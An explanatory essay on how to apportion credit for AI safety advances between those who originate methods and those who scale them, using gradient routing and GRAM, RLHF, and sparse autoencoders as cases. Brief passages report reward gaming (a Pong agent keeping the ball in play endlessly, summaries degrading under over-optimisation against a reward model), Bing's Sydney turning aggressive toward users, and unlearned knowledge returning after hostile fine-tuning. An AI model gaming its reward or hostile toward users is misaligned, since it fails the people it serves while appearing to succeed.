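# Dividing credit for AI safety progress between those who had the idea and those who scaled it

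## What is credited when an institution is credited with safety progress?

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing harm, whether through misuse or through behaviour their developers did not intend. Universities do some of it, the companies that build AI models do a growing share, and non-profits and training programmes do much of the rest. Often one group has a useful idea and tries it on a small model, and another group, with more engineers and many more chips, gets it to work on a large one. Crediting an institution with safety progress means saying how much of the result is due to it. There is no agreed way of doing this, and the answer depends heavily on what counts as the result and what the credit will be used for.

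A recent method for removing dangerous knowledge from language models shows the difficulty. In October 2024, four scholars at MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors) and Alexander Matt Turner published *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a technique of the same name. After each batch of data, a neural network's training program computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which each weight should move to reduce the error. Gradient routing masks the resulting small updates differently depending on the data. Ordinary text updates the whole network, while text on an unwanted topic mainly updates extra neurons set aside for it. Deleting those neurons after training removes the knowledge. The researchers tried variants on handwritten digits, a toy grid world, and a 28-million-parameter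 model of children's stories, from which they removed what it had learned about forest stories. Their largest model had 0.7 billion parameters.

In December 2025, *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) applied gradient routing to cases where some harmful training data is mislabeled. In July 2026, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) tested a descendant of gradient routing called GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules) at seven model sizes, up to 5 billion parameters. Most of the GRAM team worked at AE Studio, a software consultancy that funds alignment research from its client business. Two members were from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which also provided some of the compute.

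In a press release the next month, AE Studio (2026) wrote that its own researchers had led the work, and quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who credited "AE Studio and Anthropic". Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* also says that AE Studio did the research in collaboration with Anthropic, and then introduces the method with "We call it GRAM". Futurum Group's analysis, *Can Anthropic’s GRAM ‘Off Switch’ Make Dual-Use AI Safer Without Killing Utility?*, names only Anthropic in its title. Neither the press release nor Anthropic's summary names the 2024 paper, but the technical post by Roland and colleagues does, and acknowledges that GRAM builds on it. Alex Cloud is an author of all three papers and was at Anthropic by the last one.

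### From idea to use

It helps to pull apart four stages: stating the idea, showing it on a small system, making it work at scale, and deploying it.

Stating the idea gives other people something definite to try. It is also the stage whose date is hardest to establish, because ideas build on earlier ones. Cloud and colleagues cite researchers who in 2021 gave each domain of text its own expert sub-network and could then switch one off, and work from 1992 that steered data to modules by its known type. An institution credited with "the idea" is credited with the first clear statement of it, and people can disagree about which statement was clear enough.

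A small demonstration gives people reason to believe an idea works, and sometimes it reveals something unexpected. When Cloud and colleagues masked the gradients for only the word "California", related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" ended up in the same place in the network, although nobody had masked those. They call this absorption. It matters a great deal in practice because nobody can label every dangerous document, and it would have been hard to predict from a description of the method alone.

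Making the method work at scale took design work and testing as well as a larger computer. Roland and colleagues gave each sensitive topic its own module, froze the general-purpose weights for part of the training on sensitive text, and switched on random modules during ordinary training so that the model would later work with any combination of them. They used real material on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and checked whether an attacker could train the knowledge back in. Their models ranged from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, a factor of 100, and the training data grew in proportion, so the largest run used about 10,000 times as much compute as the smallest. They discovered that the removal worked better as the models grew, relative to a model of the same size trained on all the data.

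The benefit itself would come from deployment, and nobody has earned credit for that yet. GRAM has not been used in any of Anthropic's production models, and the company is "not sure it ever will be." The tests measured how well the models predict text, which is quite different from how well they do a job, and Roland and colleagues list as an open problem how to turn a GRAM model into one that follows instructions.

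Here, *origination* means stating a method clearly, with or without a small experiment, and *scaling* means the engineering, data and compute used to apply it to large models and deployed systems.

### Why a small experiment leaves the question open

Small-scale results don't reliably carry over to larger scales. If they did, scaling would only take money, and most of the intellectual credit would belong to the people who had the idea.

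Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) is a clear example. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 searched for better ways to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. On a 4-billion-parameter student, their best method closed 97% of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the best the student could have reached. Two human researchers had closed 23% in a week. Anthropic then tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic points out that this trial tested one idea with one simple scoring method. A later experiment had better results. In August 2026, Anthropic reported fixes for ten kinds of misbehaviour, again found by Claude on small models, that still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is real evidence that fixes can transfer to larger models, though the difference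 in size was fairly small.

A good method can also look poor in a small test. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models from 4 million parameters upwards and found the small ones far more sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings (such as the learning rate) that a researcher fixes before training. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the settings they sampled came close to the best achievable result, against 28.1% at 134 million. With 4 or 16 settings per model size, they could not see the regular improvement with scale, and they needed 256 to measure it accurately. They studied general pretraining, not safety methods, but a small group that tries a safety idea with a handful of settings could be misled in the same way.

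Some methods may also show their full benefit only at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that innovations whose benefit grows with compute can look modest in small runs, so nobody can identify them before committing serious resources. If that is right, whoever pays for the large test contributes knowledge as well as money, and different kinds of institutions are likely to find different methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that academic labs already work, to some extent, on algorithms that make better use of small training runs.

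### The institutions

*Academic* institutions are universities. *Industry* institutions are companies that build AI models. *Independent* ones are non-profits, training programmes such as MATS, and researchers with no affiliation.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes what each kind of institution has and lacks. Academics are free to choose their questions but have little compute. Companies have the models and the compute, but a former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff combing through papers for unflattering implications, which discouraged people from starting some projects. Non-profits are quick and fairly free but rely on a small circle of donors. Transformer also reports a complaint from academic language researchers that newcomers to interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) keep "rediscovering" existing methods,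 which is a dispute about who originated them.

The gap in equipment is very large. In 2023, Eastwood reported in *Study: Industry now dominates AI research* that the average industry model was 29 times the size of the average academic one. Transformer estimates that training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. A non-profit offers outside safety researchers a free cluster, described in Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster*, with 80 GPUs.

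Many contributors don't fit neatly into the three groups. AE Studio is a commercial firm, but it sells software and consulting and needed Anthropic's compute, so for purposes of credit it is closer to the independents than to the model builders. The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body and belongs to none of the groups, but it funds research. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports that its fund has £27 million for about 60 projects and provides compute along with the grants. Researchers also change employers. An originator of gradient routing now works at Anthropic, but the 2024 paper came from a training programme. Any total for "universities" or "companies" therefore depends on whether credit follows the person or the employer at the time.

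### What counts as progress

"Safety progress" can mean a method that makes models behave better, a tool for finding faults in them, or a finding that changes what researchers try next. Who gets credit depends on which of these is meant.

If only better-behaved models count, there is no credit to divide yet for the line of work from gradient routing to GRAM, because no deployed model uses it. If findings count, the 2024 group already has a strong claim, since two later teams built on its work. Roland and colleagues have one too, for showing that knowledge an after-the-fact "unlearning" technique appeared to have removed came back almost completely after a little hostile training. That result has little to do with their own method, but it gives anyone planning to rely on that technique reason to reconsider. If fault-finding tools count, credit goes to people who may never have improved a model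 themselves, such as the makers of Petri, an open-source program that simulates conversations to catch misbehaviour. Anthropic used Petri to check the ten fixes.

Center for AI Safety's *Research Projects* uses a narrower definition, which excludes work that makes a model safer only by making it more capable in general. Under that definition, a company gets no safety credit if its next model makes fewer dangerous mistakes only because it is more capable. The rule makes sense for a group that wants to add something the market would not supply. But it is hard to apply to methods that improve both safety and general capability, as many people would say reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does. RLHF trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.

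### What the credit is for

A prize committee wants to reward past work, a funder wants to decide whom to support next, and a historian wants to explain how something came about. A single number for credit would probably not serve all three.

A prize committee, a funder and a historian may divide credit differently. Suppose two researchers publish a method in January, and a second team, which has never seen their paper, publishes the same method in March. A company reads the January paper and spends a year making the method work on large models. The prize for the idea should go to the January pair, who did the work first. A funder should be more careful, because without that pair the field would have had the method only two months later. Their record is therefore weak evidence that another grant to them would add much. The company's year of work may have been harder to replace, but if the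 company would have paid for it anyway, a grant for that work adds nothing either. A historian has to include the January paper because the company used it, and would mention the March paper as a sign that other researchers were likely to find the method too.

Funders reason about the future in this way. In February 2026, OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the UK institute's fund. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reported OpenAI's argument that developers are uniquely placed to do research that needs large models, and that outside teams should explore work that fits no single company's roadmap, including work that would still matter if today's dominant methods "turn out not to scale". This argument is about what independent groups could add, so someone could accept all of it and still believe that they have achieved very little so far.

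### Comparing with the world without them

The funder's question is about *counterfactual credit*, the value of what happened minus the value of what would have happened without the contributor. The second value is easy to get wrong. Without gradient routing, developers would still have had LoRA, an existing technique that attaches small trainable add-ons to a finished model. Roland and colleagues found that LoRA did about as well as GRAM in their main experiments, though GRAM was better when several modules ran together and when half the training data had no labels. So on present evidence, the counterfactual value of the whole line of work is its margin over LoRA, which is much smaller than the headline result.

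*Replaceability* is how likely it is that someone else would have made the same contribution, and how soon. Roland and colleagues mention NULLs, a similar method from the same period, which suggests that by 2026 more than one group could have produced something like GRAM. This is weaker evidence about replaceability in 2024, because by 2026 everybody could read the original paper.

*Replacement cost* is the money, labour, compute and time it would take to get the same contribution from another source. The nine copies of Claude found their small-model training method for about $18,000. That is cheap for an idea and a small demonstration, if the task has a score that a machine can optimize, but the money did not cover finding a method that worked on Sonnet 4.

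When a result needed both the idea and the scaling, removing either one removes all the value, so each contributor can claim the whole of it. The Shapley value is one way to make the shares add up. It averages what a contributor adds over every order in which the parties could have joined.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without a particular contributor, so people use proxies. The most familiar is the citation count, the number of later works that refer to a paper. It is public and easy to obtain, but it depends on authors' citation habits. Radu and Rocher (2026), in *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models*, warn that careless authors cite famous figures and articles and overlook the original sources. Adoption, meaning documented use of a method in training, testing or running a deployed system, is closer to the purpose of safety research. But it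 comes late, and the companies that could document it decide how much to disclose. The third proxy, replacement cost, is the only one that directly addresses what else could have filled the gap, though somebody has to estimate it. The three already disagree about gradient routing. Both successors cite the 2024 paper, it and GRAM both score zero on adoption, and replacement cost depends heavily on whether LoRA counts as a substitute.

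## Who deserves credit for reinforcement learning from human feedback?

RLHF has long been in commercial use, unlike gradient routing. By 2022 OpenAI was using it to train models for paying customers, and later that year the company used it to build ChatGPT. People who know the history well still disagree about how much RLHF mattered and how much later it would have been developed if its developers had worked on something else.

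Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but nobody can write a formula for a clean table or a helpful answer. RLHF therefore uses a second program, the *reward model*, which learns to predict people's judgements. The first program trains against those predictions, so people don't have to judge every attempt.

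### The university work

Half of this existed at the University of Texas at Austin in 2008. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, had people watch a program play Tetris and signal approval or disapproval of its moves. The program fitted a linear model to those signals to predict how much the trainer would approve of a move, based on how the move would change the board. It then played the move with the highest predicted approval. By its third game it was clearing about 66 lines on average, while the best self-taught program in their comparison cleared 5 at the same stage. Three of the self-taught programs eventually did far better, and one reached 586,103 lines after 3,000 games.

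Other researchers had already let people reward agents such as robotic dogs and a character in an online world. Knox and Stone (2009) added a learned model of the person's approval, so that the program could carry on after the person stopped responding. Their paper, *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, showed in two tasks that people without technical training could train programs this way. For one task, Tetris, Knox and Stone told trainers to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of real training.

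TAMER lacked two parts of RLHF. Its trainers scored single actions and never compared two stretches of behaviour. It also chose actions only for the immediate approval it predicted, so Knox and Stone did not class it as reinforcement learning. They assumed that a good trainer already takes an action's later consequences into account when scoring it.

The comparisons came from other academics a few years later. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag at Université Paris-Sud had programs learn from preferences between whole runs of behaviour. Johannes Fürnkranz, at the Technical University of Darmstadt, and his colleagues formalised reinforcement learning from preferences instead of numerical rewards. Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli at Oregon State University asked for preferences between shorter stretches of behaviour.

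Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind built on this work in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They acknowledge that they follow the same basic approach as Akrour's group, and that their way of asking for feedback closely follows Wilson's. They also point out how limited the earlier experiments were. Akrour's group had worked on small discrete problems and on continuous ones with four degrees of freedom, and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-chosen features. Wilson's group used no human judges and generated the feedback from its own statistical model.

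### How comparisons become a reward

Christiano and colleagues showed a person two clips of a program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. The reward model, a neural network, gives a number to each moment of a clip, and the numbers add up to a total *R*. At the start these totals mean nothing. To compare them with the person's answers, the researchers turned them into a probability:

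P(person prefers A to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If the two totals are equal, the formula gives 50%. If A leads by 1, it gives 73%, and if A leads by 2, it gives 88%. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula in 1952, long before the field existed, and chess ratings work on a similar principle.

The researchers then penalize the reward model for bad predictions. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the clip the person chose. If clip A's total is 1 higher than clip B's, the penalty is 0.31 when the person chooses A and 1.31 when they choose B. Training adjusts the network to make the penalties as small as possible over all the comparisons so far, which raises the totals of clips like those people chose. Only the difference between two totals affects the prediction, so the researchers can fix the average at zero.

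The program then trains by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model's numbers in place of a score. As its behaviour changes, people compare new clips and the reward model learns from those comparisons too. When Christiano and colleagues instead gathered all the comparisons at the beginning, a program trained on Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept the ball in play endlessly.

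Language models need one more term. The program's output is now a piece of text *y* written in response to a request *x*, and the reward becomes

reward = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here *r* is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the text, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the original model gave to it. If training has made a text ten times as likely, the penalty is 2.3 times β. The penalty keeps the model's output close to the kind of text that people judged to train the reward model. If the penalty is too small, the model learns to produce badly written text that scores well. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) optimised more and more strongly against one of their early reward models. The summaries improved at first and then got worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively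 correlated with people's preferences.

### From robots to ChatGPT

The 2017 experiments were cheap. Christiano and colleagues put the cost of an Atari run at about $25 for computing and $36 for labour at the US minimum wage. On eight simulated robotics tasks, a program trained with 700 comparisons did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. Seven Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, with mixed results; on one of them, the program never got past the first level with human feedback. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in under an hour. It's hard to see how anyone could have written a reward for backflips by hand. They asked for roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group, but the clips were so short that this took less than ten times as much human time.

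"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", which most people treat as the origin of RLHF, describes its main contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning, meaning reinforcement learning with large neural networks. That description is accurate, because the approach had already been published, but nobody had shown that it could work on hard tasks with a practical amount of human time.

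Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, all at OpenAI, next applied the method to language in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They took the penalty term from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues. For text in a set style, 5,000 comparisons were enough, and people preferred the result to the original model's text 86% of the time. Summarization took 60,000 comparisons and worked less well. The model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, perhaps because the hired labellers treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by people, but not to the first three sentences of the text.

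The next OpenAI team, Stiennon and colleagues, put much of its effort into the labellers, giving them detailed instructions, answering their questions in a shared chat room and checking their work. The team collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on these comparisons to human-written ones 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, 43% of the time. Reinforcement learning for the team's biggest model took about 320 GPU-days, compared with about a day on one chip for an Atari run in 2017.

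OpenAI then developed InstructGPT by applying the method to the kinds of requests its customers were sending. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers written by people, using about 13,000 prompts, then fitted a reward model to rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts, and finally ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 more. The paper became famous for finding that labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when the researchers gave GPT-3 examples in the prompt to help it follow instructions. At equal size, labellers chose InstructGPT 85% of the time.

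The computing behind this was small next to what OpenAI had already used to train the underlying model. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a day's work for a machine doing a million billion operations a second). Imitation training at full size added 4.9 and reinforcement learning added 60, together 1.8% of GPT-3's total. A university could perhaps have found the computing for this extra training, but it would not have had GPT-3 to start from, or the customers' requests.

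InstructGPT was safer than GPT-3 in some ways but not others. On tasks where the answer should come only from the supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It wrote about 25% less toxic text when the prompt asked it to be respectful. But it was no less biased, and when asked for toxic text it produced more than GPT-3 did, because it was better at following instructions.

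The table separates the ingredients that people had published before the 2017 paper from those that arrived with larger models.

| Ingredient | Published before the 2017 paper? | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a person's approval and acting on the prediction | Yes | Knox and Stone, University of Texas |
| Asking people to compare stretches of behaviour | Yes | Akrour's and Wilson's groups, universities |
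| The formula that turns comparisons into scores | Yes | Bradley and Terry, 1952 |
| Deep networks for the reward model and for the program it trains | No | Christiano and colleagues, OpenAI and DeepMind |
| A pretrained language model as the starting point, with a penalty for drifting from it | No, though the penalty came from Jaques and colleagues | Ziegler and colleagues, OpenAI |
| Close management of labellers | No | Stiennon and colleagues, OpenAI |
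| Requests from real customers, and ordinary text mixed into training to protect other skills | No | Ouyang and colleagues, OpenAI |

Developers have since added other methods to post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable one. Reasoning models learn much from rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests, and another model often does the judging that people did in 2022. Some developers skip the reward model and fit the language model directly to the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization. Preferences still matter where no program can check the answer. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it still used a reward model of human preferences for general requests when training its R1 reasoning model. The leading American companies publish too little about their 2026 training for outsiders to tell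 how much of it is RLHF.

### Would somebody else have done it?

Two months after ChatGPT launched, Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI in early 2021, defended his part in developing RLHF in a forum post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Some people in AI safety had come to think that RLHF did harm because it made AI more useful, which drew more money into building dangerous systems. Christiano replied that RLHF was going to happen sooner or later, and that the more commercially important it was, the more likely someone else was to do it. He still thought doing it early was worthwhile because it let researchers start on the harder problems that come after it.

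Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, where the post appeared, disagreed in the comments. He argued that if RLHF was bound to happen, some other lab interested mainly in capabilities should have built it between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He put that gap at a year and a half, but it was closer to two and a half years, which strengthens his argument. He said the only other such lab with its own RLHF pipeline was Anthropic, which he didn't count because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

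Christiano pointed to John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. He thought Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, would have done RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka was unimpressed, since Schulman also cared about safety and might have dropped the work if somebody had persuaded him that it sped up commercialization. He wanted to see RLHF teams in organizations with no ties to Christiano. DeepMind would struggle to meet that standard, because it co-wrote the 2017 paper and later hired Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's first language-model project.

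The research papers support Christiano on the idea itself. Ziegler and colleagues mention that Florian Böhm and colleagues were also learning a reward for summaries from human ratings in 2019, and they list earlier attempts to use human feedback in translation and dialogue. OpenAI's project was much bigger than that of Böhm's team, which used ratings of about 2,500 summaries, but more than one group had thought of applying learned human judgements to language.

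The evidence on the large-scale version is thinner, and I think Habryka has the stronger case. OpenAI published its methods as it went along, so by late 2020 any well-funded lab could have read a detailed description of the technique, with results showing that feedback beat a tenfold increase in model size. By Habryka's count, no lab without OpenAI's people acted on it before ChatGPT. Perhaps, as Christiano believed, the others would have done so once there was money in it. But that would still have meant a delay, and if it had lasted two or three years, the people who did the work early deserve credit (or blame) for those years.

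Christiano himself conceded what he called the most compelling argument against the work having had much impact. The point of doing RLHF early was to clear the way for more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. He had expected these methods to start producing interesting results with fairly small models, but he underestimated the size needed by about two orders of magnitude. Most of the follow-up work did not go well on GPT-3. He wrote that one could therefore have waited for others to build RLHF and spent the time on approaches better suited to small models.

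### Would supervised training have done as well?

How much credit RLHF deserves also depends on what people would have used instead. The obvious alternative is supervised training, where the model imitates good answers. Christiano thought it worked nearly as well, and that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if trained this way on good dialogues. He thought ChatGPT took off because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, and because the public had not noticed how far language models had come. Habryka thought RLHF was much more flexible, and that supervised data would have been painful to collect and poor at keeping a chatbot away from controversial remarks.

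The closest published test favours RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers chose the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT over a supervised model of the same size 73% of the time. But the comparison was uneven, because InstructGPT's training used the same demonstrations plus all the rankings. Stiennon and colleagues had faced this problem two years earlier and acknowledged that they could not collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations. Neither experiment shows what supervised training could have achieved with the same human effort.

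Christiano relied on another comparison, between two commercial models that OpenAI released in 2022. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the outputs that human reviewers rated highest, and text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning against a reward model. He had seen only modest differences between them. Some users in the thread found ChatGPT plainly better at conversation than text-davinci-002, and others attributed its success to the free and convenient interface. But even text-davinci-002 had learned from people's ratings of a model's own answers. If that model counts as the substitute, then the reinforcement learning was replaceable, but much of the benefit still came from human feedback.

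In February 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which soon became aggressive towards users. Habryka saw this as the experiment they had needed. He accepted a guess by the writer Gwern Branwen that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, and concluded that supervised training gave a product no company could sell. Another commenter objected that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither of those had used RLHF. I don't think Sydney is strong evidence, because the claims about how it was trained are guesses.

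A more useful suggestion in the thread was that RLHF improves a model's good answers only modestly but does more to reduce how often it gives terrible ones, and that the frequency of terrible answers determines whether a company will release the model. This is plausible, but the InstructGPT results don't clearly support it. In one human evaluation of toxicity, the supervised model was the least toxic of those compared, though labellers liked its text least.

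### The ten-billion-dollar estimate

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT was worth something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it raised OpenAI's value and set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He later attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. He considered the extra investment harmful because he thought it brought dangerous AI closer.

Christiano found the figure unreasonable at first. He argued that the public would have noticed how good language models had become anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out, so ChatGPT only brought investment forward. He also objected that if every cause got credit on this scale, the total would be many times the variation to be explained. This second objection is weaker than it looks because, as noted in a later comment, the variances of independent causes add, so a hundred causes worth $10 billion each would together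 produce a typical swing of only $100 billion.

Habryka then explained his estimate. He guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, that it could vary by about half from year to year, and that about half of that variation depended on which products took off. Product success could therefore change investment by $50 billion to $125 billion, and ChatGPT would need to account for only 8% to 20% of that to reach $10 billion. Christiano had not realized that Habryka was counting so broadly, and could probably accept an increase of 2% to 5% in total investment.

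Christiano and Habryka ended up disagreeing about how many weeks later human-level AI would have arrived without the ChatGPT release. Christiano guessed 1 to 4 weeks, and Habryka guessed 8 to 16. Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 made a difference of a few days. None of these guesses is based on much data, and the first two are for ChatGPT as a whole, not RLHF alone.

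People disagree about whether RLHF's developers deserve credit or blame, as well as how much. Anyone who thinks RLHF was essential to ChatGPT has to give them a large share of the responsibility for what followed, including the AI race. If RLHF was easy to replace, as Christiano thinks, he avoids most of the blame but also loses most of the credit for making deployed models behave better. He would still deserve credit for helping research by developing it early, though he had doubts about some of that benefit himself.

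### What the institutions can claim

Universities have the best claim to the idea. Knox and Stone's learned model of approval and the preference work of 2011 and 2012 contain the main parts of the method, and the 2017 team knowingly built on them. But Ouyang and colleagues write that RLHF was originally developed for simple simulated robots and Atari games, and cite the 2017 paper and a sequel to it for this, so within five years the usual account of the origin had moved from universities to companies. The early academics weren't mainly worried about AI safety. Knox and Stone wanted people who couldn't program to be able to teach a machine, and wanted it to learn without a long series of damaging mistakes. It seems wrong to deny them most of the credit for safety progress because of their motives, since a model trained with their idea behaves the same whatever they had in mind.

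OpenAI has the best claim to credit for the scaling and for a good part of the invention, since its researchers were the first to combine a reward learned from human comparisons with a large pretrained language model. The same people did much of the inventing and the scaling. Christiano co-wrote all four papers from 2017 to 2022, though by the last he had moved to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. Jan Leike worked on the first paper at DeepMind and helped lead the last at OpenAI.

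Company researchers took the decisive step in 2017, when they moved the method from toy problems to hard ones for reasons of safety. Christiano and colleagues presented their work as a step towards solving the mismatch between human values and the goals people give to machines. Christiano had been writing about the approach since 2015, when most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. At OpenAI he considered using artificial feedback to make the first experiment easier, but his manager, Dario Amodei, talked him into using real people.

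## Who deserves credit for sparse autoencoders?

RLHF took about fourteen years to go from experiments with Tetris to products with paying customers. The sparse autoencoder, a tool for studying what goes on inside a language model, went from synthetic data at a start-up in December 2022 to GPT-4 in eighteen months. The people involved kept good records of who borrowed what from whom, so the history is fairly easy to trace. The method's value is much harder to judge, and one of the companies that scaled it has since moved most of its effort to other work.

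### What the method does

Each neuron in a language model produces a number, its activation, for every piece of text it processes. The obvious way to study a model, looking at which text makes a given neuron active, often fails because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

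The leading explanation is *superposition*. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it encodes each concept as a pattern across many neurons. Only a few concepts come up in any one piece of text, so the patterns rarely interfere with each other.

Researchers use a sparse autoencoder to recover those patterns. It takes a list of activations *x*, perhaps 512 numbers, and converts it into a longer list *c*, perhaps 4,096 numbers, nearly all of them zero. It then rebuilds the original by adding up patterns, each multiplied by its number in the longer list:

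x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + c₃f₃ + …

Each *f* is a *feature*, a direction in the space of possible activations, and each *c* is the strength of that feature in this piece of text. Nobody chooses the features in advance. Training adjusts them to minimize

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α(|c₁| + |c₂| + |c₃| + …)

The first term is the squared error of the copy, and the second is a penalty for using features. Suppose α is 0.1. A copy that uses one feature at strength 3 and has a squared error of 0.5 has a loss of 0.8. A more accurate copy, with a squared error of 0.1, has a loss of 0.9 if it needs five features with a total strength of 8. Training minimizes the loss, so it yields the less accurate copy with one feature. If α is too small, the autoencoder uses every feature a little and the features have no specific meaning, but if α is too large, the copy loses too much information.

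To interpret a feature, people read the text that activates it most. Bricken and colleagues found three features for base64, a way of writing computer data in ordinary characters. One responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The third puzzled them until they noticed that its examples decoded into readable text. Much of the method's appeal is that it can find distinctions like this one, which nobody had been looking for.

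However, people use "feature" to mean both the directions an autoencoder learns and the concepts the model itself is supposed to work with. Much of the later argument is about whether these are the same.

### From photographs to language models

Bruno Olshausen and David Field, then at Cornell University, published their work on sparse coding in 1996. They showed that a program made to describe natural photographs with only a few active elements at a time learns elements much like the edge detectors in the brain's visual system. Language researchers later used sparse coding to find structure in word vectors, the lists of numbers that stand for words in a language program. Manaal Faruqui's group at Carnegie Mellon University did this in 2015, and Sanjeev Arora's group at Princeton did so soon afterwards. Another academic group, led by Anant Subramanian, did something similar with a sparse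 autoencoder.

In 2021 Zeyu Yun and colleagues, including Olshausen, applied the approach to a 12-layer transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. According to Bricken and colleagues, Yun's team looked for fewer features than the model had dimensions, which would not undo superposition.

Universities therefore had most of the parts by 2021. But the current wave of work began with an Anthropic paper from September 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition*, which studied superposition in tiny networks. It suggested three ways around superposition, one of which was dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders.

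*Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* followed that December, from Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge at Conjecture, a London AI safety start-up. They generated artificial activations from features they had chosen themselves, with twice as many features as dimensions, and trained a very simple autoencoder on them. To their slight surprise, it recovered the original features almost completely, even when it had up to eight times as many features as it needed. Their results on a small six-layer language model were unclear, but they published anyway so that other people could start on the problem.

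Conjecture's code was proprietary, so Hoagy Cunningham and other independent researchers wrote their own and reported their progress online over the following months. Trenton Bricken at Anthropic, who had commented on Conjecture's draft, also replicated the result on artificial data.

### Two papers in the autumn of 2023

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, came out first, in September 2023. The team came from MATS, the non-profit EleutherAI, the Bristol AI Safety Centre and Apollo Research, a safety organisation that Sharkey had joined. They studied two models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. To score a feature, they had GPT-4 describe it from examples, then had a language model use the description to predict where else the feature would be active. OpenAI had developed this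 test for neurons. The features scored well above neurons and above the directions that older statistical methods found, but the advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last one.

They also showed that features affect what a model writes. When they removed a feature that responded to apostrophes, the model became less likely to write the "s" that often follows one.

Bricken and colleagues published on 4 October. Their model had a single layer with 512 neurons, so the independent researchers had worked on larger models. Anthropic used more data and did a deeper analysis. It trained its autoencoders on 8 billion activations, with up to 131,072 features, and found that more data made the features sharper. It also compared two models that differed only in their random starting points. The median correlation between a feature in one model and its closest match in the other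 was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This is some evidence that the features were not just an accident of one training run.

If either group had never started, somebody would still have shown within weeks that the method worked on a small language model, so each group deserves little counterfactual credit for that finding alone. Each group also did things the other hadn't. Anthropic took the other group's multi-layer results as a sign that the method could work on bigger models. Anthropic's paper gave other researchers advice on training and a far more detailed account of what features look like.

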